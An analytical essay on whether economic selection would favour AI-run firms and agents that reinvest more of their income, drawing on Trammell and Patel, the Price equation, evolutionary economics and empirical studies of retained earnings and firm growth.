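# Whether economic selection can act on the reinvestment strategies of AI firms and agents

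## The argument for selection on reinvestment and what it requires

Economic selection is change in the mix of firms, or of their strategies, that happens because some firms grow faster or last longer than others. Nobody has to intend it. If bakeries that open at five in the morning earn more than bakeries that open at eight, and spend the extra money on opening more shops, then after some years most of a city's bread will come from early bakeries, even if no baker ever changes their hours. Economists borrowed the idea from evolutionary biology and have argued since the 1950s about how much it can explain.

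Reinvestment is an obvious place to look for selection. Each year a firm earns income, pays part of it out, and puts the rest into machines, buildings, software or computing power that will earn more income later. The fraction it puts back is its reinvestment rate (s), and the income it earns per year on each unit of capital is its return on capital (r). Suppose two firms of equal size both earn 20% a year, ignoring wear and tear. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, so they grow at 20% and 10% a year. After thirty years the first firm is about 13.6 times as large as the second, and its share of all capital (x) has risen from 50% to 93%. This shift of capital toward owners whose capital grows faster is called differential accumulation.

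Human owners have mostly not reinvested consistently enough for their capital to compound this way, because founders retire, heirs spend, and boards change their minds. A firm run by AI systems, or an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal over long stretches with little supervision) that controls funds, might keep the same reinvestment policy for much longer. If some of these firms and agents reinvested a larger share of their income than others, and kept doing so, they would come to own most of the capital. Their strategy would then be the typical one in the economy, whether or not anyone wanted that.

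### Trammell and Patel's version

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel stated the claim carefully in their December 2025 essay, *Capital in the 22nd Century*. The essay is more about people, families and charitable trusts than AI firms, but the logic doesn't depend much on what kind of entity holds the capital.

Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 book on inequality, which held that wealth concentrates over the generations unless wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt the process, because the rich save a larger fraction of their income and earn higher returns on it. They think this was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers to be productive, but will probably be right about the future. Two workers get a lot out of their first two hammers and very little out of a third. So as the rich accumulate capital, each new unit earns less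 than the last, the return on all capital falls, and wages rise because workers have more equipment. Economists call capital and labour gross complements when they work together in this way. The falling return partly offset what the rich as a group gained by saving more. Trammell and Patel cite a review by Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not substitute easily for labour, at least in the United States.

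Full automation here means that machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, and might even earn high wages, but production would not need them. The return on capital need not fall as capital accumulates, because an extra hammer can come with a robot to swing it. Nearly all income would go to the owners of the machines.

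In such a world, Trammell and Patel argue, income inequality would settle at some high but steady level if four things were equal across everyone:

- the tax rate,
- the absence of shocks to wealth,
- the saving rate,
- the interest rate, that is, the return on capital.

Their illustrative figure for that steady level is a Gini coefficient of 0.95, where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means one person receives all income. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. The 0.95 figure is for the mild case, in which the four equalities hold. If saving or returns differ persistently, holdings diverge without limit even when taxes and shocks are equal.

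Trammell and Patel expect differences in both saving rates and returns to persist. The rich have historically saved more, and any persistent difference will compound, whatever its cause. Returns differ because some investments are open only to large investors. The fraction of American corporate capital in private firms, which small savers mostly cannot buy into, rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. New firms currently have an equalising effect because they make new fortunes for their founders, which reshuffles the ranking of the rich. That effect would end once the entrepreneurs are machines that somebody owns and passes on.

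Selection also depends on how much risk investors take. Suppose an investment gains 60% or loses 50% on the toss of a coin. Its average return is 5%, yet an investor who stakes everything on it every round will typically lose about 11% a round, because one gain and one loss together turn 100 into 80. An investor who stakes a sixth of their wealth each time will typically gain about 0.4% a round. The Kelly rule is the general formula for choosing stakes that maximise expected log wealth, and therefore the long-run growth rate. Trammell and Patel note that if everyone saves at the same rate and faces the same opportunities, investors who come close to the rule will almost surely end up with nearly all the world's wealth, given enough time.

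So the earth goes to those who start out richest, who are most patient (or save as if they were), who follow the Kelly criterion most closely when they invest, and who are most willing and able to commit themselves to continuing this way. Trammell and Patel contrast this with Eric Kaufmann's earlier forecast that groups with high birthrates would inherit the earth. They add that a permanent cap on inequality would make Kaufmann's forecast right after all. Selection favours savers when capital can compound, but it favours large families when capital per head is kept equal.

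### What full automation changes

Automation does two things in this argument, and critics have attacked only one of them. It keeps the return on capital from collapsing, and it removes wages, which work against differential accumulation.

A person with capital K and a yearly wage W has income rK + W. If that person saves a fraction s of it, their capital grows at the rate s(r + W/K) − δ, where δ (depreciation) is the fraction of capital that wears out or goes obsolete each year. The W/K term is large for someone with little capital and small for someone with a lot, so it pulls their holdings back together. Suppose two people own all the capital and earn equal wages, and one saves 90% of income while the other saves 50%. If wages make up half of all income and keep pace with capital as it grows, the 90% saver's share of capital climbs to 75% and stops there, because at that point both people's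 capital grows at the same rate. If wages make up only a tenth of all income, the share settles at about 94%, and with no wages it approaches 100%.

Saving rates here are fixed habits. If people instead choose how much to save, capital can become fully concentrated even when they earn wages. Frank Ramsey conjectured this in the 1920s, and Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved that when households cannot borrow, the most patient one owns the entire capital stock after some finite time along every equilibrium path. The impatient households run down their capital and live on their wages. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin add a steady inflow of newcomers with no capital and find that this can prevent full concentration, though the most patient may still end up owning everything.

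Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replied to Trammell and Patel within weeks, focusing on the return on capital. For labour's share of income to fall to zero, either machines must substitute for people perfectly, leaving no task at which humans have even a comparative advantage, or capital must outgrow labour forever. The second requires the return on capital, after depreciation, to stay above what savers demand for waiting (Albrecht suggests 3–5% a year) at every level of accumulation. One lasting bottleneck, such as land, would prevent this. Fast progress in AI also makes last year's equipment obsolete, which raises depreciation, so the same progress that makes machines better substitutes for workers also raises the return that new investment must earn before depreciation. Albrecht thinks Trammell and Patel overlooked the possibility that capital's share of income rises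 to 50, 60 or 70% and then stops rising.

This looks like a good objection to the zero-wage endpoint, but it is a weaker objection to differential accumulation. In the example of the two savers, capital earns only half of all income, and the bigger saver still ends up with three quarters of the capital. A falling return slows the process, for a reason the accounting below explains.

### Alchian, Friedman, Winter and Penrose

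In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian proposed studying firms' results instead of their intentions. Textbooks assumed that firms maximise profit, but under uncertainty every action has a range of possible results, and no one can know beforehand which action will turn out best. Firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning or accident led them there. Alchian illustrates this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has gas stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the travellers still on the road tomorrow will be, although none of them planned their route. The standard for survival is also relative, as in a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs.

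Alchian also took luck more seriously than many who later cited the paper. Borrowing from the mathematician Émile Borel, Alchian imagined two million Parisians pairing off to toss coins, one toss a second, eight hours a day, with each pair playing until the winner of the first toss falls back to even. After ten years, a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing. So a firm's long life or great size is weak evidence that its strategy was good. The same caution applies to reinvestment, because a firm can grow enormous through luck, and its reinvestment rate, whatever it is, then applies to more of the economy's capital.

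Milton Friedman made a stronger version of the argument in 1953. In a passage quoted in *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), he wrote that a business that happens to act as a profit maximiser would, whether from habit, chance or anything else, will "prosper and acquire resources with which to expand". He argued that other businesses lose resources and survive only if outsiders supply more, and concluded that economists could go on assuming profit maximisation. Alchian had claimed only that the better of the strategies actually tried would do better.

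Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, built a model to find out what would have to be true for Friedman's conclusion to follow. In the model, profitable firms grow by reinvesting their profits, loss-making firms shrink, and firms that break even stay the same size. Tokumaru lays out the steps in *Innovation and Organization*, and three of Winter's points bear directly on reinvestment.

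Selection requires something that lasts, and in firms this is the rules that guide their actions. Winter separated the action a firm takes from the rule that produces it, such as a rule for setting prices or deciding how much to invest. If a firm chose its actions at random every year, one good year would not help predict the next, and the growth it brought would not make any way of behaving more common.

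Selection does not distinguish between rules that lead to the same action. In Winter's equilibrium, several different rules survive because they all yield the profitable action at the prevailing prices. Selection would favor some over others only if conditions changed greatly and for long enough. This is a little unnerving in the case of AI, because one system might reinvest 90% of its income because it values growth without limit, and another because its owner asked for a ten-year expansion, and selection would favor neither until circumstances changed.

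Less viable firms can prevail if enough of them keep entering. Successful firms also change the prices of what they buy as they expand, which may make some other rule the most profitable. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe their 2002 model, in which inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones for this reason.

Edith Penrose, who later wrote a classic theory of how firms grow, objected in 1952 to the whole comparison with biology. She argued that a theory of the firm loses its main explanation if it leaves out human motives, above all the search for profit. She also argued that firms act to change their surroundings, so nobody can list the conditions of survival in advance. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, points to another of her complaints, which most readers passed over, that talk of natural selection gives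 the growth of firms an "aura of 'naturalness'" and turns attention away from decisions, ethics and public policy. Penrose quoted John D. Rockefeller, who had likened the growth of a big business to breeding a rose, with the early buds sacrificed for one splendid flower. By the 1990s she was praising the growth of evolutionary thinking in economics.

These objections don't undermine the arithmetic behind the claim about reinvestment, which doesn't depend on biology and applies equally to two savings accounts. The objection about motives is stronger, because owners and governments can see that someone is outgrowing them and may respond by saving more themselves, copying, or changing the law. The objection about naturalness is also fair, and Trammell and Patel would presumably agree with it, since they spend half their essay on taxes that could stop the process.

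These older writers also differ from Trammell and Patel in what they let vary. Growth is roughly the reinvestment rate times the return, s times r. Alchian, Friedman and Winter were interested in r: profitable firms outgrow unprofitable ones, and reinvestment is only how profit turns into size. Trammell and Patel suppose that in the long run everyone with a given budget will get equally good investment advice from AI, so that differences in growth will come mostly from s and the appetite for risk. Earlier theory had already suggested that s deserved attention of its own. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 model by Dutta and Radner in which a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends never keeps more than a certain sum in the business, so a bad enough string of losses bankrupts it. The rules that are best for survival differ from those that are best for expected profit. In Blume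 and Easley's own 1992 model of an asset market, a trader who saves at the highest rate of anyone and spreads investments according to the true probabilities of events ends up with all the wealth. Trammell and Patel expect wealth to go to investors with roughly the same traits.

### The accounting

The whole argument fits into three lines. Let firm i have capital Kᵢ, earn a return rᵢ on it and reinvest the fraction sᵢ, while a fraction δᵢ of its capital wears out each year. Its capital grows at the rate

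gᵢ = sᵢ·rᵢ − δᵢ

Its capital share xᵢ is Kᵢ divided by all capital. The growth rate of a ratio is the growth rate of the top minus that of the bottom, and total capital grows at the average of the firms' growth rates, with each firm weighted by its share. Hence

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(gᵢ − average g)

A firm gains share exactly when it grows faster than average, so it can lose share while growing, or gain share while shrinking if other firms shrink faster.

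What happens to the strategies? Define the average reinvestment rate as the sum of xᵢ·sᵢ over all firms, so that it describes the typical unit of capital and not the typical firm. It can change because shares move between firms or because firms change their own rates. Differentiating, and putting in the equation for the shares, gives

d(average s)/dt = Cov(s, g) + average of dsᵢ/dt

where Cov(s, g) is the covariance of reinvestment and growth, a measure of how far firms that reinvest more also grow faster. Averages and covariance both use capital shares as weights. If all firms have the same return and the same depreciation, depreciation drops out and the covariance becomes r·Var(s), the return times the variance of reinvestment rates across firms. This is why Albrecht's falling returns slow selection without stopping it: halve r and, for a given spread of strategies, selection runs at half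 speed.

This is a form of the Price equation, which George Price first derived in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives the general version for any population that turns into another. If z is some trait of each "parent", Δz is the difference in z between a parent and its offspring, and w is the parent's fitness (its share of the new population divided by its share of the old one), then the change in the average of z equals Cov(w, z) plus the average of w·Δz. The covariance is selection, and the second term, called transmission, covers everything else. For firms, the parent is this year's firm, the offspring is whatever capital descends from it next year, and transmission is how faithfully a strategy persists in its holder and passes to successors and copies. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe use the equation to analyse selection in populations of firms.

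In this bookkeeping, every unit of the new population must trace back to exactly one parent. A start-up that a larger firm funds therefore counts as that firm's descendant, and if the start-up reinvests less than its parent, the difference appears as a loss in transmission.

Some critics find the Price equation empty because it is an identity, true whatever happens. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer saying that the team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replied that someone learning football needs to hear exactly that. Both points apply here. The equation cannot predict whether AI firms that reinvest more will take over, but it shows what one would have to measure to find out.

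If three firms of equal size reinvest 50%, 70% and 90% of their income, and each earns 20% on its capital, their average reinvestment rate is 70% and the variance is 0.0267. Selection then raises the average by 0.2 × 0.0267 a year, or about 0.53 percentage points. If a tenth of all capital wears out each year, the firms grow at 0%, 4% and 8%, so selection can act without any firm going bankrupt.

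If the reinvestment rate inside every firm also falls by one percentage point a year, transmission subtracts 1.00 points, selection adds 0.53, and the average falls by 0.47 points a year. The table shows both cases, with growth compounding continuously.

| Year | Capital share of the firm that starts at 50% | Share of the firm that starts at 70% | Share of the firm that starts at 90% | Average reinvestment rate, strategies fixed | Average reinvestment rate, every firm slipping a point a year |
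|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 10 | 21.2% | 31.6% | 47.2% | 75.2% | 65.2% |
| 25 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% | 81.5% | 56.5% |
| 50 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% | 87.0% | 37.0% |

The capital shares are the same in both cases. A uniform slippage doesn't change the gaps between firms' reinvestment rates, so the firm that starts out reinvesting 90% of its income still ends up with 87% of the capital, although by then it reinvests only 40%. Ownership has concentrated as calculated, but the strategy that caused it has not lasted. Concerns about who will own the economy are therefore separate from concerns about what the owners will be like, and only the latter require strategies to persist.

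Selection also slows as it moves capital into one firm. With strategies fixed, it adds 0.53 points a year at the start but only 0.13 by year 50, when that firm holds most of the capital and little variance is left. At that stage, a slippage of about 0.15 points a year in the leading firm alone would cancel the effect of selection, whereas at the start the same firm would have had to slip by 1.6 points a year.

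### The conditions

In biology, *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) gives three conditions for selection: individuals differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and parents and offspring resemble each other in the relevant respect. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary, examines whether such summaries are adequate, and offers two new ones. The slipping firms in the table show why one might want a replacement. They differ, their differences affect growth, and each firm's rate this year correlates perfectly with its rate last year, yet the average rate falls. Parent and offspring rates can be correlated even while every firm's rate is falling, and the Price equation accounts for that fall.

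For selection to keep acting on firms, their reinvestment rates must keep differing. The speed of selection depends on the square of the spread in those rates. If the three firms reinvested 68%, 70% and 72%, a tenth of the original spread, selection would run at a hundredth of the speed, and the average would rise by about half a percentage point in a century. Variation can vanish because selection uses it up, because firms copy one another, or because many firms run on the same underlying AI model and so invest alike. A government could also remove it. Trammell and Patel mention a legal minimum on spending, which would stop dedicated savers from outgrowing everyone else. It would extend to individuals a rule that already requires American foundations to pay out 5% of their assets a year.

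The second term of the equation is transmission. Winter wrote that without a causal link between one generation's characteristics and the next's, there is "no natural selection and no evolution". Trammell and Patel illustrate the same condition with their fourth heir, who is able to commit, and they think AI agents may find it much easier than humans to bind themselves to a policy. In the example, a slippage in reinvestment rates of only 0.53 percentage points a year is enough to cancel the effect of selection. A firm that went from reinvesting 90% to reinvesting 80% over two decades would be slipping at about that pace.

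Selection for reinvestment requires that firms that reinvest more grow faster. Gardner writes the selection term as the slope of fitness on the trait times the variance of the trait, and when all firms earn the same return r, the slope is r. But if a firm that reinvests 50% picks only its best projects and earns 28%, a firm that reinvests 90% must also fund worse projects and earns 15.6%, and a firm in between earns 20%, then all three grow at the same rate. Selection has no effect in this case, even though their strategies differ. How steep the slope is among real firms is an empirical question. As with Alchian's coin-tossers, when there are only a few large firms, chance alone can make reinvestment and growth appear related or unrelated. Gardner's remedy is to use expected fitness instead of realized fitness, which is easier in theory than in practice.

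Selection also needs time, which Lewontin's list omits, perhaps because biologists can usually assume there is enough of it. In the example, ten years of undisturbed selection move the average by about five points. At a 5% return, the same three firms would need forty years to move it that far. Trammell and Patel expect returns in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5%, which would speed up selection, though other things might then be changing just as fast.

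Lewontin's list also omits property. No authority can reassign a finch's descendants to another finch, but a firm keeps its capital only as long as courts, governments and rivals let it. The growth equation therefore needs another term for what the holder loses each year to taxes, seizure or theft. In the earlier example of three firms growing at 0%, 4% and 8%, a yearly levy of 4% on the middle firm's capital and 8% on the fastest firm's would keep each firm's share at a third of the total, however much they reinvested.

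## Whether firms that reinvest more grow faster

Selection favours reinvestment only if firms that reinvest more also grow faster, and they may not. Leaving out wear and tear, a firm that reinvests 90% of its income and earns 10% a year on its capital grows at 9% a year, while a rival that reinvests 60% and earns 20% grows at 12%. If they start at the same size, the rival is about 2.3 times as large after thirty years and holds 69% of their combined capital. Over that time, selection has lowered the average reinvestment rate, weighted by capital, from 75% to 69%.

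A firm that reinvests more can grow faster than its rival even if it earns a lower return. In this example, the heavy reinvestor grows faster if it earns more than 13.3%, two thirds of its rival's return. It loses this advantage if its return falls at least in proportion to the rise in reinvestment, as happened to the firms that ran short of good projects. Managers who enjoy running a large company can make this worse by funding projects long after the good ones have run out.

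Data on firms can also mislead in the other direction. A firm that happens to develop a very profitable product has good reason to reinvest all its earnings, and it will grow fast. Compared with less profitable firms, it will have both higher reinvestment and higher growth, although the product caused both. This covariance still counts as selection for reinvestment in the Price equation, but it would disappear once the firm ran out of good uses for the money.

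### Money from investors

The growth rate s·r − δ assumes that a firm can expand only by spending its own income. Many firms also sell shares or borrow. If eᵢ is the money that firm i raises from outside in a year, as a fraction of its capital, then

gᵢ = sᵢ·rᵢ + eᵢ − δᵢ

and a firm can grow quickly with no profit at all.

The technology journalist Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50% in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, while its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, a margin of about −109%. The adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal's. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* also warns that an operating loss is not the same as cash spent. Anthropic's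 revenue rose about 47% to $16.96 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 15%. The comparison is rough because the two companies count sales through partners differently, but they grew at nearly the same rate even though their margins differed by more than 120 percentage points.

Company accounts also understate reinvestment, because American accounting rules treat most research spending as an expense in the year it occurs. A company that spends heavily on developing new models can therefore report a loss, even though an economist would call that spending investment. If it were counted as investment, OpenAI might show a positive income and a reinvestment rate above 100%, which is possible only with outside money.

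That money depends on what investors expect. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had raised the first $11 billion, about as much as one quarter's adjusted loss. A year of losses at the third-quarter rate would come to roughly $44 billion, which OpenAI could cover at that valuation by selling about 3.5% of itself. If investors valued it at $125 billion, it would have to sell about 35%, and it could hardly do that for many years in a row. OpenAI's strategy is the same in both cases, and only the investors' forecast differs.

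Where firms rely on outside money, investors' expectations strongly influence which firms survive and grow. While investors believe that spending will pay off, the firms that spend most raise most. But those expectations can change within months, and the same firms are then the most exposed to a loss of funding. A firm that funds itself from its own profits grows more slowly but is less vulnerable to such changes.

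With outside finance, a firm's growth can also differ from the growth of its owners' wealth. Suppose a firm pays out all its income, and its shareholders use every dividend to buy shares in other firms. The firm's reinvestment rate is zero, but its owners' capital still compounds because they reinvest everything. Modigliani and Miller argued in 1961 that in a frictionless capital market, shareholders would be equally well off whether they or the firm did the reinvesting. Evidence about firms' dividends is therefore more useful for predicting which kinds of firm become common than for predicting who ends up owning the economy, which depends on how much owners save out of everything they receive.

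### Productivity and growth

Most of the evidence on selection among firms concerns efficiency. *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) covers 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, mostly from 2000 to 2007, and excludes firms with fewer than 20 employees. It measures productivity as value added per employee, which is sales minus the cost of everything bought in except labour, divided by the number of workers. This doesn't measure reinvestment and is closer to r than to s, since a firm that gets more out of each worker usually earns more on its capital too.

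Their first test splits the growth of an industry's productivity into two parts. One comes from firms that improve. The other comes from changes in firms' shares of employment, which under selection would shift from inefficient firms to efficient ones. They couldn't see firms being born or dying, so the test covers only selection among existing firms. In the median industry, nearly all of the growth came from improvement inside firms. Shifts between firms accounted for 10% of it in France and slightly less than zero in Germany, where workers on balance moved to less productive firms.

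The second test asks how much of the variation in firms' sales growth productivity can explain.

| Country | Firms | Productivity growth due to shifts between firms | Variance in sales growth explained by productivity | Explained by productivity and lasting differences between firms together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 15,371 | 10% | 19% | 41% |
| Germany | 7,296 | −1% | 18% | 65% |
| Britain | 10,428 | 6% | 14% | 40% |
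| United States | 3,049 | 9% | 15% | 52% |

The percentages are medians across industries. An earlier study of French and Italian manufacturers by Bottazzi and colleagues found that productivity explained only 3% to 5%. Dosi and colleagues report higher figures partly because they also count each firm's average productivity over the years. If anything, their figures are too high, since growth can also raise productivity. They expected stronger selection in Britain and the United States, which have freer markets, but did not find it.

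In their regressions, a firm's sales growth rises by about 0.2% for each extra 1% of productivity this year, and falls by about the same amount for each extra 1% of productivity last year. The two effects cancel for a firm that is more productive than its rivals year after year, so faster growth goes with a recent improvement in productivity. The lasting gaps between firms are large, and in Britain a firm one standard deviation above its industry's average was more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below. Differential accumulation needs a lasting trait that brings lasting extra growth. Productivity was a lasting trait among these manufacturers, but on this evidence it brought almost no lasting extra growth.

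This counts only partly against selection on reinvestment. In the textbook chain, an efficient firm makes more profit, reinvests it and grows. If efficient firms tend to pay out the extra profit, or spend it on something other than expansion, the chain breaks at s, and productivity will look unimportant even though reinvestment matters a lot. The last column of the table shows that something other than productivity, which stays constant within each firm, explains roughly another 20% to 45% of the variance in growth. Reinvestment policy could be part of this, as could the owner's ambition, a good location, a patent, or luck that lasted for the seven or so years of the sample.

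Growth is also noisy. The standard deviation of yearly sales growth within an industry was about 20% in France and 40% in Britain. The growth rates of the two firms at the start of this section differ by three percentage points. If each year's luck is independent and has the French standard deviation, it would take about 90 years for the expected gap between them to equal one standard deviation of the gap that luck alone would produce. Luck averages out across thousands of firms, so selection can still move the total, but it doesn't average out across a handful of AI companies.

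### Retained earnings and later growth

The best-known result on retention is that earnings across the American stock market grew more slowly after companies retained more of them. The standard view predicts the opposite, because a company that pays out less today invests more and so should grow faster. If shares sell at 15 times earnings, and companies permanently cut their dividends from 50% of earnings to 25%, expected growth has to rise by 1.7 points a year for shareholders to do as well as before. Arnott and Asness (2003), in *Surprise! Higher Dividends = Higher Earnings Growth*, sorted the months from 1946 to 1991 into four groups by the fraction of earnings that companies were paying out, and compared real earnings growth over the following ten years. Earnings shrank by an average of 0.4% a year after the months in the lowest payout group, and grew by 1.3%, 2.7% and 4.2% a year after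 those in the successively higher groups.

Arnott and Asness acknowledge that fifty-five years contain only about five separate decades, so they tested many variations. The relationship also holds from 1871 to 1945, though more weakly. When they measure growth over five years instead of ten, it has the same sign in every thirty-year window since 1871. It also looks much the same before and after 1980, when companies began to buy back their own shares on a large scale. This comparison matters because buybacks return money to shareholders without showing up as dividends.

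High payout ratios could predict faster earnings growth for a reason unrelated to reinvestment, because companies are reluctant to cut dividends when earnings fall. Suppose a company normally earns $4 a share and pays $2. In a bad year it earns $2.50 and still pays $2, so its payout ratio rises from 50% to 80%. If earnings then return to $4 and stay there, they will have grown 4.8% a year over the ten years from the bad year, but the high payout didn't cause that growth. Arnott and Asness tested for this by adding the previous ten years' growth to the regression, and separately by comparing current earnings with their twenty-year average. In the postwar data, the payout ratio kept most of its predictive power in both tests. They acknowledge, however, that the payout ratio may itself be the best available measure of how depressed earnings are, in which case the tests can't show whether it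 predicts growth only because earnings are recovering.

Their other explanation is empire-building, in which managers who hold a lot of cash spend it on projects that shareholders would not have funded. Some evidence from outside the stock market supports this. Since 1947, the fraction of earnings that companies retained has had a correlation of 0.66 with the economy's total investment as a fraction of GDP, so the retained money probably did go into investment. GDP also grew more slowly in the decade after years of high investment.

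The evidence so far compares different periods, but selection needs firms that reinvest more to outgrow other firms operating at the same time. Zhou and Ruland (2006), in *Dividend Payout and Future Earnings Growth*, studied individual companies and also found that those with high payouts tended to have strong earnings growth afterwards. The same doubt applies here, because a single company's earnings can recover from a bad year just as the market's can.

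Michael Cooper, Huseyin Gulen and Michael Schill reported in 2008 that American companies whose total assets had grown fastest went on to earn low returns for their shareholders. Share returns depend on the price investors paid as well as on what the companies earned, so the fast-growing companies may have invested badly, or investors may have been too excited about them. Either way, someone who put money into the fastest-growing companies ended up with less than someone who put it into companies that were barely growing, and that is the relevant comparison for who accumulates capital.

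These studies suggest that, among firms run by people, a high reinvestment rate has often come with a return on the extra money low enough to cancel much of the advantage of reinvesting more, and perhaps all of it. None of them shows that reinvesting more makes a firm smaller, since earnings per share can stagnate while a company's buildings and machines accumulate.

### What markets select for in theory

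The market selection hypothesis is the claim that competition weeds out firms that fail to maximise profit and investors who hold mistaken beliefs. In Friedman's version, selection works by two routes. Profitable firms have more of their own earnings to reinvest, and they attract outside money more easily. Blume and Easley's *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002) models each route separately and gets quite different answers for the two.

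In their model of retained earnings, each capitalist owns one firm and can't borrow, lend or buy into anyone else's. Every year the capitalist splits the firm's revenue between consumption and next year's inputs. Survival depends on β times R, where β is patience, the weight the capitalist gives to next year's consumption compared with this year's, and R is the amount another dollar put into the firm returns a year later. If one capitalist's product stays above another's by a steady margin, the other's share of capital shrinks to nothing. An owner with β = 0.97 whose firm returns $1.10 on the dollar has a product of 1.067. A less patient owner with β = 0.92 whose firm returns $1.20 has a product of 1.104, so if the gap lasts, the more patient owner's share shrinks to nothing. This repeats the example from the start of the section, except that the owners now choose how much to reinvest.

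When owners are equally patient and use the same technology, only the profit maximisers survive, as Friedman said. But prices change as the winning firms expand, and Blume and Easley construct cases in which capital therefore moves in cycles indefinitely.

With a capital market, selection among firms more or less vanishes as a separate process. If every investor forecasts correctly, nobody funds an inefficient firm, so there are no inefficient firms to eliminate. If some investors forecast wrongly, a firm's fate depends on what happens to the investors who believe in it.

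One of Blume and Easley's examples has two good technologies, A and B, and a wasteful copy of B that produces 20% less from the same inputs. A stubborn investor always puts 87.5% of their savings into A and the rest into the wasteful copy. A second, informed investor funds only A and B, and forecasts the prices that would hold if everyone were well informed. The informed investor ends up with all the wealth only if they start with more than about 99.94% of it. Otherwise their share eventually fluctuates between about 38% and 71%, and the wasteful firm stays in business. The informed investor's forecasts would be right only if the stubborn investor were absent. With the stubborn investor present, too little money goes into A at first, so A's return rises and the stubborn investor, who is heavily invested in it, does well. An investor who could predict prices correctly whatever anyone else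 did would win, at least in Blume and Easley's examples, but they think it unreasonable to assume that such people exist.

If people can trade insurance against every possible event and are equally patient, those with correct beliefs end up with the wealth, though Hongjun Yan has estimated that this would take centuries. Real markets don't offer insurance against everything. In a result from Blume and Easley's 2006 paper, optimists push share prices so high that well-informed investors sensibly save less and spend more now. The well-informed investors are right about the shares, but they eventually disappear from the market because they save less. Similarly, in an AI boom, enthusiasts who keep reinvesting at high prices may come to own much of the industry, even if their forecasts are worse than those of the people who sold to them.

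Mistaken investors can also affect share prices without being rich. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2003) models a market in which a persistent pessimist trades with someone whose beliefs are correct. A quarter of the way through the life of this economy, the pessimist has almost certainly lost nearly all their wealth to the other trader. Yet over a wide range of outcomes, share prices still swing about five times as much as they would if either trader were alone in the market. The pessimist's remaining money is bet on disasters, which strongly affect share prices even when they are unlikely. Firms that sell shares in such a market would raise money at prices that partly reflect the beliefs of investors whom selection has almost eliminated.

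### Why firms that maximise dividends fail

The theory most favourable to reinvestment concerns survival. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, explain why a firm that maximises dividends, which is their definition of profit maximisation, eventually goes bankrupt. They assume that extra capital earns less than the market rate of interest inside the firm, so the firm does best to pay out nothing until its capital reaches some threshold, and then to pay out everything above it. Each time it reaches the threshold, it faces the same small chance of a run of losses long enough to wipe it out, so it fails with probability 1 and in a finite expected time.

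Firms that hold more back can last forever. Suppose a firm earns 10 a year on average, with a variance of 400 (so a typical year is off by about 20), and starts with capital of 100. If it pays out a constant w each year, its chance of never going bankrupt is

1 − exp(−2 × (10 − w) × 100 / 400)

A firm that pays out nothing has a 99.3% chance of avoiding bankruptcy. The chance falls to 92% at a payout of 5 and 39% at a payout of 9, and bankruptcy is certain at 10 or more. In this model, retaining money helps a firm survive even though the money earns nothing extra, because it absorbs losses.

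Dutta and Radner argue that investors would fund a firm that holds back money to survive, as long as some firms are more productive than the market requires. If investors demand a 10% return and a firm could deliver 15%, its founder can offer them 10% and use the rest freely. As new firms keep arriving, the ones that will live forever accumulate while the number of living profit maximisers levels off, so eventually almost none of the surviving firms maximise profit. Letting firms raise fresh money after a bankruptcy changes little if each rescue costs more than the last. Takeovers might change more, since a company with a large idle reserve is an attractive target.

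The owners, however, can do well even if the firm fails. Until then they receive dividends worth more in expectation than under any other policy, and they can put these into new firms. Dutta and Radner show that thrifty firms outlast generous ones, but whether the wealth of thrifty owners also grows faster depends on what owners do with their dividends.

Firms with market power may face another kind of selection. Schaffer argues in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm can improve its chances relative to profit-maximising competitors by doing something that lowers its own profit, if it lowers theirs more. Building too much capacity to push down everyone's prices might be an example. This overinvestment would look like a mistake in the firm's own accounts but could still help it win.

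### Which of these problems AI-run firms would share

Some of the reasons reinvestment has paid badly depend on firms being run and staffed by people. Managers keep dividends fixed through good years and bad because they are reluctant to disappoint shareholders, but an AI-run firm could just as easily pay out a constant fraction of its profits. Firms also lose efficiency when they grow faster than their managers can cope with, which is called the Penrose effect after Edith Penrose. Human managers are scarce and take years to learn a particular business. If a firm could copy an AI manager that already knew the business, it should lose less efficiency when it grows fast. Extra machines can also earn little because there aren't enough workers to run them, and full automation would remove that shortage.

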